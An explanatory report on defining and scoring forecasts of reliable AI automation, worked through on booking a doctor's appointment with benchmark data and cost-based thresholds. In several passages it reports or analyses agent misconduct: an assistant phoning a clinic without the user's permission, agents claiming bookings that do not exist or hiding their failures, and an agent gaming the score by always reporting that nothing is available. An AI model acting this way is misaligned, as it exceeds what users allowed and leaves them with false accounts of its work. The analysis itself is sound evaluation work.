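# Forecasting when AI agents will reliably automate a task, and scoring the forecasts

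## What a forecast of reliable automation claims

A forecast of reliable automation is a prediction that, by some date, an AI system will do a particular job well enough for people to leave the job to it. Everyday wording makes such predictions hard to check. "AI can book a doctor's appointment" is true if a system has done it once, in a demonstration, with a cooperative clinic. But a patient may take it to mean that she, and nearly anyone else, can hand over the request and get the right appointment without supervising the system. The second may come years after the first, so a forecaster has to say which one the date refers to.

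AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as filling in forms on websites, operating software and making telephone calls. Most consist of a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) and software that turns the model's output into clicks, keystrokes or speech. An attempt is one complete run at one concrete request, from when the user hands it over until the agent stops. Many things can go wrong during an attempt. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* gives the examples of a website changing its layout, a shop running out of stock, and a person on the phone asking something unexpected or refusing to deal with an automated caller. When such things happen, the user may still have to step in.

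### Capability and reliability

An agent is capable of a task if it can succeed at it at all. Its reliability is the probability that it succeeds, unaided, on a new case drawn from the full range the claim covers. One filmed success is enough to show that an agent is capable of a task, but it shows very little about the agent's reliability.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured the gap between succeeding once and succeeding reliably. They built 507 simulated business errands, 104 of them in travel and hospitality, each with a simulated customer and a working set of company records, and had every model attempt every errand twenty times. An attempt passed only if the records ended up in the required state with no stray changes (a few errands also had conditions on the agent's final message). Qwen3.8-27B, a model that anyone can download, succeeded at least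 once on 89.35% of the errands and all twenty times on only 10.93%. Across all attempts, its success rate was 51.70%. A company could truthfully advertise the 89.35% figure, but the success rate per attempt comes closest to reliability, provided that the errands resemble the ones people will actually hand over.

In the same experiment, failures were concentrated in certain errands. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of its attempts overall. It completed 47.53% of the errands all twenty times and succeeded in about 36% of its attempts at the rest. If its chance of success had been the same on every errand, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them all twenty times. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that an average success rate hides how consistently an agent solves each task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026),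 an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 of them every time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026), uses "reliability" more broadly. There the word also covers how steady an agent is under disturbance, how well it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. The paper finds that reliability in this sense is improving more slowly than accuracy. The narrower sense, the success rate on fresh cases, is easier to put into a forecast, but the paper helps explain why "leave the job to it" demands so much. The researchers argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may make a useful assistant, because a person checks its work before it takes effect. If nobody checks the work, every failure reaches the patient.

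Current agents are some way from that standard on everyday errands. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday digital tasks using the live web. The best agents passed 54.55% of the tasks, and 32.30% of all runs passed. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested older models earlier in the year, found a best score of 33.3% on 153 tasks on working websites, including purchases, job applications and appointment bookings.

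Neither number estimates how often an agent would succeed at booking a doctor's appointment. The tasks in *EverydayBench* are mostly research, comparison and planning, and the pass mark is strict, so an agent can find all the right information and still fail because one part of its write-up is poor. *ClawBench* is closer to booking, but Zhang and colleagues left out websites that require a government ID or a code sent by phone, and some clinics may well require one of these.

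### Five things to fix

Two people could both accept the claim "AI will reliably book doctor's appointments by 2028", watch the same events until then, and still disagree about whether it had come true. To prevent that, the forecaster has to specify the task population, the success criterion, the reliability threshold, the test and the date.

The task population is the full range of cases the claim covers. A repeat visit to a family doctor with an online calendar is one kind of case, and a first visit to a specialist who requires a referral is another. In TechTarget's *Are AI agents the key to optimizing online appointment scheduling?*, Maggie Gentry of Community Health Network, an American health provider, calls healthcare booking "a gated process" because the provider, the specialty and the referral process each control who gets through. Success rates can depend heavily on which cases are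 included. Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 80.71% of attempts at retail errands but 49.95% in travel and hospitality. It also matters whose agent is used. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that Amazon sells clinics an agent that answers incoming calls from patients. The clinic cooperates with that agent from the start but may not cooperate with a patient's own agent calling from outside, so success by one is poor evidence about the other.

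The forecast also needs a success criterion, the written rule that decides whether an attempt counts as done. Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) gives completed screenings as the next measure in its headline. An agent could do well on bookings and badly on completed screenings. A doubling of bookings is also not a success rate, since it leaves out how many attempts failed. The rule also has to cover patients for whom no suitable slot exists. Kayser cites a 2025 survey that put the average wait for a non-urgent physical with a family doctor at 23.5 days across American metropolitan areas. If the rule requires an appointment within two weeks, many attempts will fail however good the agent is.

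A forecast also has to define "reliably" with a number, the reliability threshold. At 90%, a hundred patients in every thousand end up without the right appointment, compared with ten at 99%. The choice may change the forecast date considerably. In *New Paper*, a post accompanying the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. They have not measured this, but if they are even roughly right, two forecasters using different thresholds are hardly forecasting the same event.

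The test is easy to overlook, but its rules can change the result. When a timeout or crash interrupted an attempt, Huang and colleagues discarded it and reran the task until a run finished cleanly. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a test of reliability should count the crash as a failure, because a patient whose agent crashes halfway through a booking has no appointment. Zhang and colleagues let agents work on real websites but blocked the final submission. This spared businesses from fake orders, but it also meant that the test did not include a business confirming an order. Someone also has to run the test, or the forecast can't be scored, however good the agents have become.

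The forecaster should give an exact deadline, because "by 2028" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. The forecaster should also say whether the deadline applies to the test or to the publication of its result.

With all five fixed, the sentence might read:

> On or before 31 December 2028, an AI agent working without human help will succeed in at least 475 of the 500 cases in a test, with one attempt at each. An organisation independent of the agent's developer must run the test with real clinics. The cases are a random sample of requests by adults in the United States for a routine appointment with a family doctor. An attempt succeeds if the clinic confirms an appointment that meets the patient's written requirements on doctor, time and insurance, and the agent books nothing else. If no such appointment exists, the attempt succeeds if the agent reports this.

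The threshold here is 95%, which the test approximates by requiring 475 out of 500, although an agent slightly below 95% could pass by luck. Each of these choices is open to dispute. Someone else might prefer 99%, or Germany, or specialists. That would be a different forecast with a different probability, but it would be clear that the two forecasts differ.

### Passing the test, selling the product, wide use

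When people name a year for the automation of some job, they may mean when an agent first passes a test like the one above, when a company offers the service to the public, or when most people use it. These events happen at different times, and not always in that order.

A company can offer a product before any agent has passed such a test. In 2026 Google and Zocdoc, an American booking service, announced that they would let users of Google's chatbot Gemini book appointments with doctors in Zocdoc's network of more than 200,000 providers. TechTarget's *Zocdoc, Gemini deal lets users book appointments in the chatbot* gives no success rate. Human workers can also fill in where an agent falls short, as they did for some calls by Google's phone agent Duplex and in an internal trial at Meta that The Business Times describes in *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*.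 An agent might also pass the test but remain unreleased because it costs too much to run or because its developer fears the liability.

Wide use depends on even more people. According to a June 2026 survey that TechTarget cites, 47% of patients had used a chatbot to look for a healthcare provider, up from 31% at the end of 2025. That is fast growth, but searching for a provider doesn't commit a patient to anything. Ordinary online booking is a less encouraging precedent. In 2022 survey data that TechTarget also reports, about 70% of patients said they still had to call the doctor's office when they tried to book online.

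In *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026), Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, says that health systems must either block patients' agents or build their own. Blocking agents would delay wide use. If the test involves real clinics, it could also delay when agents pass the test, because an attempt fails when a receptionist hangs up on the agent, just as it does when the agent misreads a calendar. Zhang and colleagues already saw websites' defences against automated visitors stop many agents. A forecaster who cares only about the agent's skill could exclude clinics that refuse automated callers. The sentence above includes them because patients care mainly about whether they get an appointment.

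A researcher who says 2028 and a hospital manager who says 2035 may not disagree, if the researcher means the date an agent passes a test and the manager means the date agents do the task for most patients. From here on, "reliable automation" means the day an agent passes the test.

### Probabilities and scores

Nobody knows whether the sentence about the 500 cases will come true, so a forecaster can give it a probability, which shows uncertainty that a plain yes or no would hide. As an illustration, a forecaster might give it a 40% chance of coming true by the end of 2028 and a 65% chance by the end of 2030. The probability for the later deadline can't be lower, because an agent that has passed by 2028 has also passed by 2030. Some forecasters calculate these probabilities from measured trends, such as the trend in the length of tasks that agents can complete, and others rely on judgement.

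This forecast contains two percentages that readers easily confuse. The 95% is how often the agent must succeed, and the 40% is the probability the forecaster gives to some agent reaching that level in time. A forecaster can be nearly certain that agents will reach 80% reliability by 2028 and very doubtful that they will reach 99%.

A single outcome cannot show that a 40% forecast was wrong, because events with a 40% chance often happen, though more often they don't. But people can score the forecast once they know the outcome. A scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number, which is better the more probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Confident mistakes get the worst scores. Under a well-designed rule, forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they really believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate or to hedge toward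 50%. Over many forecasts, about four in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gave 40% should happen.

A forecast with a deadline can resolve yes on any day that an agent passes the test, but it can resolve no only at the deadline. A forecaster who thinks the sentence about the 500 cases is far too optimistic will therefore get no credit for that view before January 2029.

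## Turning "book a doctor's appointment" into a testable task

The sentence about the 500 cases doesn't settle how to score every case. An agent might book the right slot after inventing the patient's date of birth. A clinic might require a referral that the patient doesn't have, or a contractor in a call centre might secretly phone the clinic for the agent. If the tester decides how to score such cases after seeing the results, the outcome depends partly on what the tester was hoping for, so the forecaster should write down the scoring rules beforehand.

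### The request

A patient's insurance can strongly affect whether a clinic offers an appointment. For *Insurance Status, Language, and Access to Care*, researchers phoned 50 orthopaedic offices about a child with a knee ligament injury. Among the offices they reached, 73.8% offered an appointment when the child had private insurance and 19% when the child had public insurance. The caller's language made no difference in that study, but it may elsewhere. For *A qualitative mystery shopper study*, Melgoza, Ismail and colleagues (2025) listened in while callers posing as patients tried to arrange a first primary care visit in the Los Angeles, Houston and New York areas. The callers said they had Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They got an appointment in 31 of 66 calls in English and 18 of 63 in Spanish. Some receptionists hung up when the caller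 asked whether anyone spoke Spanish.

A tester who used only privately insured English speakers would probably overestimate every agent's success rate. The safest course is to recruit adults who are about to book a routine visit, drawn from a survey panel that represents the United States. Developers often deliberately choose a harder mix of cases. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built at Amazon in which simulated patients talk to an agent with a booking tool. Two-thirds of its 1,200 scenarios are medically complicated, to test the agents' clinical reasoning harder. That helps developers find weaknesses, but a success rate on those scenarios doesn't estimate the rate among ordinary patients.

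Another reason to use real patients is that invented ones have no insurance record for a clinic to look up. In *Evaluating the network adequacy of vision care services for children in Arizona*, research assistants posing as parents phoned 703 practices about eye exams. The researchers had to exclude practices where a request for identifying details cut the call short. An agent with a real patient's details could continue such a call, and the test should include what it does next. Invented patients would also take slots from people who need them.

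"Routine" here means a check-up or follow-up visit, with no new or worsening symptoms. The limit matters because judging symptoms is a different task from booking, and a forecast about both would be hard to interpret. Vatanparvar and colleagues describe two hypothetical agents that serve the same patient. Both use the booking tools correctly, but only one first finds out how serious the symptoms are and sends the patient to urgent care by video. Even for a routine visit, the agent has to answer a clinic's safety questions truthfully. At the urgent care centres TechTarget describes, patients must tick a box confirming that they have no emergency before they can get a slot.

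Each patient names up to three acceptable clinics. The tester shouldn't check beforehand whether those clinics welcome AI agents. *Secret shopper studies*, a guide to research in which callers pose as patients, similarly advises against first asking offices whether they take Medicaid, because this makes a biased sample more likely. Clinics that welcome agents may be unusual. *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Zocdoc's chief executive called the invitation a "contrarian move" because much of the industry is still wary. An agent tested only on Zocdoc would probably meet few refusals.

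The agent may use any route open to the patient: the clinic's website, its patient portal (the password-protected site where patients see their records) or the telephone. A website-only test would be a different and probably easier task. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, tested fourteen voice systems on simulated calls to a utility company's billing line. The best system completed 44.7% of the calls, which the researchers had selected to be difficult. Across all fourteen, completion fell from 38.7% on a quiet line to 8.6% when a television was playing behind the caller. Those systems answered calls, whereas a patient's agent would make them, but it may also have to pick out one voice at a noisy reception desk. Sometimes software will answer instead of a receptionist. Amazon's agent for clinics, for example, also takes calls outside business hours, according to Kayser.

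At the start, the agent receives access to the patient's portal account and a form with the patient's name, date of birth, insurance details, reason for the visit, acceptable clinics and clinicians, free times and any referral. Receptionists may still ask something the form doesn't cover, and an agent that couldn't ask the patient would have to guess or give up. The patient may therefore answer factual questions by text and pass on login codes, but may not phone the clinic, click anything or choose between slots. Nobody else may help. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks that includes a simulated user who can answer such questions, found that agents often guessed instead of asking.

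The agent has five business days to book the appointment. It can call back, try another clinic and wait on hold as long as needed, and all of this counts as one attempt.

### What counts as booked

An attempt succeeds if, at the end of the five days, the clinic's scheduling system has an appointment for the right patient. The clinic, clinician, type of visit and time must match the form, and the clinic must accept the patient's insurance.

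The tester needs to check the clinic's record as well as ask the patient, who may wrongly believe the booking worked. The simulated caller judged its goal met in 2,072 of the utility calls, but Meyer and colleagues found that 1,122 of those, or 54.2%, had failed. The caller heard an assurance such as "your payment is recorded" but could not see whether the agent had recorded the right amount. *EVA-Bench* (2026), another voice-agent benchmark, avoids this problem by comparing the company's simulated database after the call with the database a correct call would leave. The agent passes only if they match exactly. A tester can't copy a real clinic's database, but can, with the patient's consent, look in the portal or phone the clinic to ask what it has on record.

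Some attempts will come close to success or get there by a route the patient would object to. The forecaster can rule on the likeliest in advance:

| What happens | Ruling |
|---|---|
| The agent books a nurse practitioner when the patient asked for a doctor. | Failure |
| The agent books the right appointment but leaves a duplicate at another clinic. | Failure |
| The agent books the wrong time, notices, and replaces the booking within the five days. | Success |
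| The agent invents a date of birth, and the clinic confirms the appointment anyway. | Failure |
| The agent tells the patient it has booked, but the clinic has no record of it. | Failure |
| The clinic offers a date on condition that the patient first changes doctor with the insurer. | No booking yet: the agent must meet the condition or report it |
| An employee or contractor of the agent's developer finishes the call. | Failure |

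The conditional offer is based on real calls, in which receptionists told Melgoza and colleagues that the doctor named on the patient's insurance card had to match the doctor at their office. Some gave a date anyway and told the caller to get the card changed before coming, while others wouldn't give a date until the insurer had made the change.

The result can depend heavily on whether the test allows hidden human help. When Google's Duplex got stuck on a restaurant reservation or a similar call, it could signal a human operator. Shivam cites reports from 2019 that a person started about a quarter of Duplex calls, and that 15% of the calls the AI started needed human intervention. These figures imply that the AI handled about 64% of calls alone (85% of 75%). Some of those calls may have ended without a reservation, so the AI's success rate alone could be lower. A restaurant or customer might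 not be able to tell which calls had human help. Perplexity, an AI search company, also had people supporting its shopping agent and did not disclose how often they stepped in. The tester should therefore require call recordings and staffing records from the developer.

An attempt earns no partial credit. Suppose a tester gave one point each for reaching the clinic, identifying the patient, choosing the right doctor, finding a suitable time and getting the clinic's confirmation. An agent that did everything except the last step would score 80%, even though the patient had no appointment.

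Partial credit can also make agents look much closer to finishing work than they are. *OSWorld 2.0* contains 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across several programs. The tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, defines the partial score as the average of task scores between 0 and 1, and the full-completion rate as the share of tasks that score exactly 1. In the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best partial score, 54.8%, but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. The choice of score can also change which agent ranks higher. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit, 49.5% to 48.9%, but lost on full completion, 13.0% to 18.2%.

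OpenAI's later score of 72.6% on *OSWorld 2.0* is also a partial score, so the earlier score to compare it with is 54.8%. Even two partial scores may not be comparable, because some researchers run only part of the benchmark. *RSIAgent*, for example, reports on 82 of the tasks.

Health-care paperwork shows a similar gap. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 tasks, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. A task counts as done only if the agent gets every step right, because one small omission can invalidate a submission. The best agent completed 36.3% of the tasks, while another agent got 82.8% of the individual steps right. Newer models would probably do better. None of the tasks is to book an appointment, and the benchmark leaves out login codes and CAPTCHAs, which a patient's agent may well encounter.

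### Requests that nobody could complete

Some booking requests fail no matter who makes the call. The clinic may have no free slot that suits the patient, or it may require a step the patient hasn't completed. *Weighed Down by Paperwork* covers 35 weight-loss surgery centres in North and South Carolina, of which 77.1% required at least one step before booking, such as an online application, a seminar or a referral. A clinic may also take no bookings at all. In *왜 시키지도 않은 전화를…선 넘는 'AI 비서'*, a report for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, 홍 describes a woman who asked an AI assistant to find a clinic for her boyfriend. Without permission, the assistant phoned a clinic to book a visit, and the staff told it that patients walk in without booking.

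A clinic that refuses automated callers is a different problem, because a human caller could have booked. Such refusals may become more common. According to the same report, South Korea's national health insurer now lets its call-centre staff hang up on AI callers. The appointment forecast counts a refusal as a failure, as before, though a tester could blame the clinic instead. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach in its review of failed attempts at web tasks, classing a task as broken if an anti-robot puzzle had blocked the agent.

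When a human couldn't have completed a request either, the tester can count it as a failure, leave it out, or count a correct report of the obstacle as a success. For example, an agent might make 100 calls, each for a different patient, and book 67 appointments correctly. In another 8 calls a suitable slot is free, but the agent makes a mistake in 3 and the clinic hangs up on the automated caller in 5. Nobody could have booked the other 25. The agent correctly reports the obstacle in 20 of those, and in the remaining 5 it books a time the patient can't make or claims a booking that doesn't exist.

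| Treatment of the 25 impossible requests | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | 67 of 100 | 67% |
| Leave them out | 67 of 75 | 89% |
| Count a correct report as a success | 87 of 100 | 87% |

If the tester also left out the five refusals, the rate would be 67 of 70, or 96%. The agent would then meet a 95% threshold on the same calls.

Counting impossible requests as failures penalises the agent for full calendars. Even a perfect agent would score only 75% here, and its score would fall whenever clinics got busier.

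Researchers often leave out cases that could not have succeeded. *Evaluating a Large-Scale Multi-Center Outreach Program for Appointment Booking and Patient Engagement* reports on 548,089 calls asking patients to book appointments. The callers booked an appointment in 12.1% of all calls, or 14.6% excluding wrong numbers, patients who had died and patients who already had an appointment. But in the example, leaving out the impossible requests also removes the five worst outcomes, in which a patient may turn up for an appointment that doesn't exist.

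A tester who credits correct reports keeps those five in the count and rewards an agent for recognising when to stop. Some benchmarks already test this. Bedi and colleagues include orders with missing documents, where the agent should stop. In 2% of Vatanparvar and colleagues' scenarios, the patient's details contradict each other, and the agent should notice.

However, crediting reports also rewards an agent that gives up too easily. An agent that answered "nothing available" to every request would score 25% in the example without calling anyone. It could score much higher where appointments are scarce. *Assessing access to cardiologists and endocrinologists in the Texas ACA market* (Haeder, Lou and Xu, 2026) reports that human callers got an appointment in 22.8% of their calls to cardiologists. If a tester treated all the other calls as impossible, the agent that always gave up would score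 77%.

The finished question therefore credits correct reports but also requires the agent to reach the threshold on the requests that were possible. In the example that means 67 of 75, so the agent fails. An agent that always gave up would score zero on the possible requests.

The tester also has to find out which requests were possible. After every attempt that ends without a correct booking, a trained human caller takes over the request with the same form and another five business days, which also gives the patient a second chance of an appointment. If the caller gets an appointment, the request was possible and the agent failed. If the caller fails too, the agent gets credit if it reported the obstacle the caller met. Slots open and close from day to day, so this check will sometimes be wrong in either direction.

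Mistaken rulings are common enough to justify the extra work. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 16 of them the agent had done the task, and in another 7 the task was broken. They didn't review any attempts marked as successes, so the tester should have someone recheck a sample of those as well.

### How often people succeed

An agent that books 80% of requests could be better or worse than a human assistant, depending on how often people succeed under the same rules. Secret-shopper studies give some idea of how often they do, and report lower success rates than most people would guess.

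In the Texas study, callers made 7,373 calls in autumn 2023 on behalf of simulated patients with insurance bought through the state's Affordable Care Act marketplace. They looked up specialists in the insurer's online directory and phoned to ask for an appointment. They succeeded in 22.8% of calls to cardiologists and 20.0% of calls to endocrinologists, who treat hormone disorders. Most failures happened before scheduling began. Of the cardiology calls, 37.3% failed to reach a person who could confirm the doctor's details, and 27.3% ran into a directory error, such as a wrong phone number. Only 6.5% failed for lack of capacity. When callers got an appointment, the average wait was 31.7 days for cardiology and 55.2 days for endocrinology.

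These rates are per call, but the appointment question is about requests, each of which may take several calls. A patient who can't get through will usually try again or phone another doctor. If every cardiology call had an independent 22.8% chance of success, three calls would produce an appointment 54% of the time and ten calls 92% of the time. Real calls aren't independent, since the same shortage or bad directory can make several fail, but persistence must help. The Texas callers also hung up after five minutes on hold. An agent that can wait for an hour would have an advantage unrelated to how well it talks to receptionists.

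Simulated tests mostly leave out the difficulty of reaching someone by phone. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tested voice agents on credit-card support, 98.3% of calls connected and the agents completed 63.1%. Human callers get through to some clinics more often than the Texas callers did. In *Assessment of Gynecologic Emergency Triage and Appointment Wait Times*, callers reached the front desk in 88.6% of 1,114 calls to gynaecologists, trying a second time if the first attempt didn't connect.

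A far higher figure comes from Meta, whose personal agent Muse phones American businesses to book haircuts, check stock or get quotes. According to the Reuters report in The Business Times, a Meta vice-president wrote in an internal post that human callers had succeeded 95% to 98% of the time in some tests, compared with a "lower percentage" for the AI. Refusals to deal with an AI may explain part of the gap, since one employee complained that his insurance company kept hanging up on Muse when it heard that the caller was an AI. The reported remarks don't include the number of calls, the definition of success or the AI's exact rate. Meta withdrew the human callers after employees raised privacy concerns, and the vice-president conceded that the company should have disclosed the test properly.

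Human callers succeeded about 23% of the time in one setting and reportedly more than 95% in another. The callers' skill probably explains little of that difference. A haircut needs no referral or insurance check, and the Texas callers had to rely on faulty directories. The study by Melgoza and colleagues is the closest match to the family-doctor visits in the forecast. Callers speaking English succeeded 47% of the time in that study, but all its callers were new Medicaid patients who preferred an appointment by video or phone.

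A forecaster therefore can't borrow a human baseline from another setting, and an estimated baseline is even weaker. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) compares a scheduling agent with a human receptionist whose 85% success rate it estimates from industry data. The tester should instead give a random sample of requests from the same panel to human callers from the start, with the same form, time limit and rules. The result shows whether the threshold is higher than people can reach, but it doesn't decide the forecast.

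### The finished question

The tester needs to have experience making this kind of call and no stake in the answer. A university team that runs secret-shopper surveys would be suitable. The pass mark and the number of cases are the same as in the original sentence.

> Will an AI agent pass the following test on or before 31 December 2028? A university team runs the test and judges the result. The forecaster names the team before the question opens, and the team may take no money from any developer of AI agents. It tests at least one agent in every calendar year. For each test, the team draws 500 adults at random from members of a representative United States survey panel who are about to book a routine visit with a family doctor. Each patient fills in the standard form and names up to three acceptable clinics, which the team does not contact beforehand. The agent gets one attempt at each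 request, lasting up to five business days, and may use the clinic's website, the patient portal or the telephone. The patient may answer factual questions and pass on login codes, but no other person may help. An attempt succeeds if, at the end of the five days, the clinic's records show an appointment that matches the form, and the agent has invented no facts and left no other booking in place. It also succeeds if the agent correctly reports why no such appointment was available and a human caller, given the same form and another five business days, cannot get one either. If a clinic refuses the agent because it is automated and the human caller then gets an appointment, the attempt fails. The agent passes if it succeeds in at least 475 of the 500 attempts and in at least 95% of the requests for which the agent or the human caller obtained a correct appointment. The data source is the team's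 published table of results, with one anonymous row for each request. The last attempt, including any follow-up by a human caller, must end by 31 December 2028, and the team must publish the table by 31 March 2029. If the team has tested no agent by the December deadline, the question is void.

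## Choosing how reliable is reliable enough

The finished question sets the threshold at 95%, but this report has not yet explained why it shouldn't be 80% or 99.9%. The right threshold depends mostly on how much harm a failed booking does and whether anybody notices the failure in time.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose a patient can either book an appointment herself, which always works, or hand the request to an agent. If the agent succeeds, she gains *s*, mostly the time she would have spent on hold. If it fails and nobody notices, she loses *L*. She might take a morning off work for an appointment that doesn't exist and then wait weeks for another. She can prevent this by checking every booking with the clinic, but she loses *c* on each check. When a check catches a failure, she loses *r* instead of *L*, because she has to start late and book the appointment herself. Assume for now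 that the check catches every failure.

Let *p* be the agent's reliability. Without checks, the patient gains *ps* − (1 − *p*)*L* per request on average. That is more than zero, so delegating beats booking herself, when

*p* > *L* / (*s* + *L*).

With checks she gains *ps* − (1 − *p*)*r* − *c*, which is more than zero when

*p* > (*r* + *c*) / (*s* + *r*).

Dropping the check saves *c* on every request, but each failure then costs her *L* instead of *r*. It pays to drop the check when

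(1 − *p*)(*L* − *r*) < *c*.

The table uses invented costs: *s* = $5, *L* = $200, *r* = $5 and *c* = $1.

| Decision | Condition | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Use the agent and check every booking | *p* > 6/10 | 60% |
| Use the agent where no check is possible | *p* > 200/205 | 97.6% |
| Stop checking where a check is possible | 1 − *p* < 1/195 | 99.5% |

At 97.6% reliability, using the agent unchecked becomes better for the patient than booking the appointment herself, but she should keep checking its work until it reaches 99.5%, because below that level she gains more by checking. At 98%, for example, she gains 90 cents per request over booking it herself if she doesn't check, and $3.80 if she does.

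So the same task, with the same costs, has several thresholds, and which one applies depends on who notices failures. Sometimes the agent can report its own. If it truthfully reports nine failures in ten and hides the tenth, the average failure costs $24.50, and delegating without checks is worth the cost if the agent succeeds at least 83% of the time. The finished question doesn't distinguish between reported and hidden failures. The university team could easily publish a separate count of each, and patients would probably find these more useful than the overall rate.

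The formula also gives the ratio of loss to gain that would justify a given threshold. A threshold of 95% for unchecked use makes sense if an unnoticed failure costs 19 times what a success gains, or $95 when a success gains $5. At 99%, the ratio is 99 to 1. A forecaster who puts the loss at $200 and the gain at $5 should therefore regard 95% as too low for unchecked use, unless the agent reports most of its own failures.

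*L* is the hardest of the four costs to estimate, and the thresholds depend heavily on it. If *L* is $50, unchecked delegation pays once reliability reaches 90.9%, and dropping the check pays once it reaches 97.8%. If *L* is $1,000, those thresholds rise to 99.5% and 99.9%.

*L* is an average over all unnoticed failures, so it must also include rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. Suppose one unnoticed failure in a thousand delays the diagnosis of a serious illness and costs $500,000, while the rest still cost $200. *L* then rises to about $700. Delegating without a check becomes worthwhile when the agent's reliability reaches 99.3%, and dropping the check becomes worthwhile at 99.9%. A patient who has used an agent fifty times without trouble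 has learned almost nothing about failures this rare.

### Matching people

A simpler rule is that the agent should succeed as often as a person would. This rule allows for human error, which the calculation above ignored by assuming that the patient's own bookings always work. If she gets them right with probability *h*, and her mistakes go unnoticed and do the same damage as the agent's, the threshold for unchecked delegation falls from 1 − *s*/(*s* + *L*) to *h* − *s*/(*s* + *L*). If she gets 98% right, the agent needs to get 95.6% right. It can be slightly less reliable than she is and still be worth using because it saves her time.

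People and agents may fail in different ways. Someone who phones a clinic and gets no appointment usually knows it, whereas an agent may report a booking that doesn't exist. If a human assistant and an agent both succeed 80% of the time, but the assistant reports every failure and the agent reports none, the assistant's failures cost the patient an average of $1 per request and the agent's cost $40.

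Requiring an agent only to match people can also set a very low bar. Callers in the Texas study got an appointment with a cardiologist in fewer than a quarter of their calls. An agent with the same success rate would meet that standard, but no patient would call it reliable. Comparing an agent with people is a poor substitute for asking how serious its failures would be.

### Borrowing from safety engineering

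Engineers who build aircraft and industrial safety systems have set failure targets for decades. The international standard IEC 61508 defines safety integrity levels, with lower permitted failure probabilities where a failure would do more harm. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the strictest level, level 4, requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. They also cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Aviation regulators classify failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and set the tightest limits on catastrophic ones.

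A booking forecast could use the same idea. Suppose a patient will accept an average loss of 50 cents per request from each kind of failure:

| Kind of failure | Illustrative cost | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports that it couldn't book | $5 | 10% |
| The agent claims a booking that doesn't exist | $200 | 0.25% |
| The agent cancels an operation the patient was waiting for | $50,000 | 0.001% |

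An agent could meet all three limits with a success rate of just under 90%, while another could succeed 99% of the time and still make four times as many false bookings as the limit allows. The success rate alone doesn't show which agent meets the limits, and most patients would probably prefer the one with the lower rate.

Copying the numbers is riskier than copying the method. The aviation target covers only catastrophic errors, not lesser failures such as taking passengers to the wrong place. It is also a rate per hour, while a booking threshold is a rate per attempt. If an agent spends fifteen minutes on each booking, one catastrophic error per billion hours equals one per four billion bookings, a rate too low for anyone to test.

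Service standards can mislead in a similar way. NHS England's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026) advises family doctors' surgeries to seek assurances from suppliers of AI phone systems, such as 99.9% uptime during opening hours. Uptime is the share of time a system is running, so a system could meet this standard and still misunderstand every caller. The advice also tells surgeries to carry out a clinical safety assessment, but it sets no success rate for calls.

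Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the engineers' definition of reliability applies to AI agents yet. It requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of demands on the system and fixed operating conditions, and they argue that agents in general have none of these. A forecast about one task can meet the first two requirements. The booking question, for example, has written rules for what counts as a failure, and its random sample of patients supplies the mix of demands. But its operating conditions won't stay fixed, because clinics will keep changing their websites and their policies on automated callers, so an agent that passes one year may not pass the next.

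### How many nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99.9% is three nines and 99.999% is five. In their post, Rabanser and colleagues argue that when agents work alone in high-stakes settings, the predictability of their failures matters until their accuracy reaches three to five nines. They don't think agents built on language models are on track to reach that accuracy. The range is their judgement and isn't derived from costs, but the formula offers a way to test it.

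Predictable failures cost less because someone can catch them. With the costs used here, an agent that succeeds 98% of the time and reports nine in ten of its failures gains the patient about $4.40 per request, while one that succeeds 99.5% of the time but reports none of its failures gains her a little under $4. At this level of reliability, whether an agent reports its failures can matter more than another 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

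The advantage of reporting failures shrinks as failures become rarer. An agent that hides every failure costs (1 − *p*)(*L* − *r*) more per request than one that reports them all, the same quantity used to decide whether to drop the check. For the booking, this extra cost is $3.90 at 98% reliability and about 20 cents at 99.9%. The patient might reasonably ignore 20 cents, which is 4% of what she gains from a successful booking. If an unnoticed failure cost $20,000 instead of $200, the agent would need to be 99.999% reliable to keep the extra cost at 20 cents.

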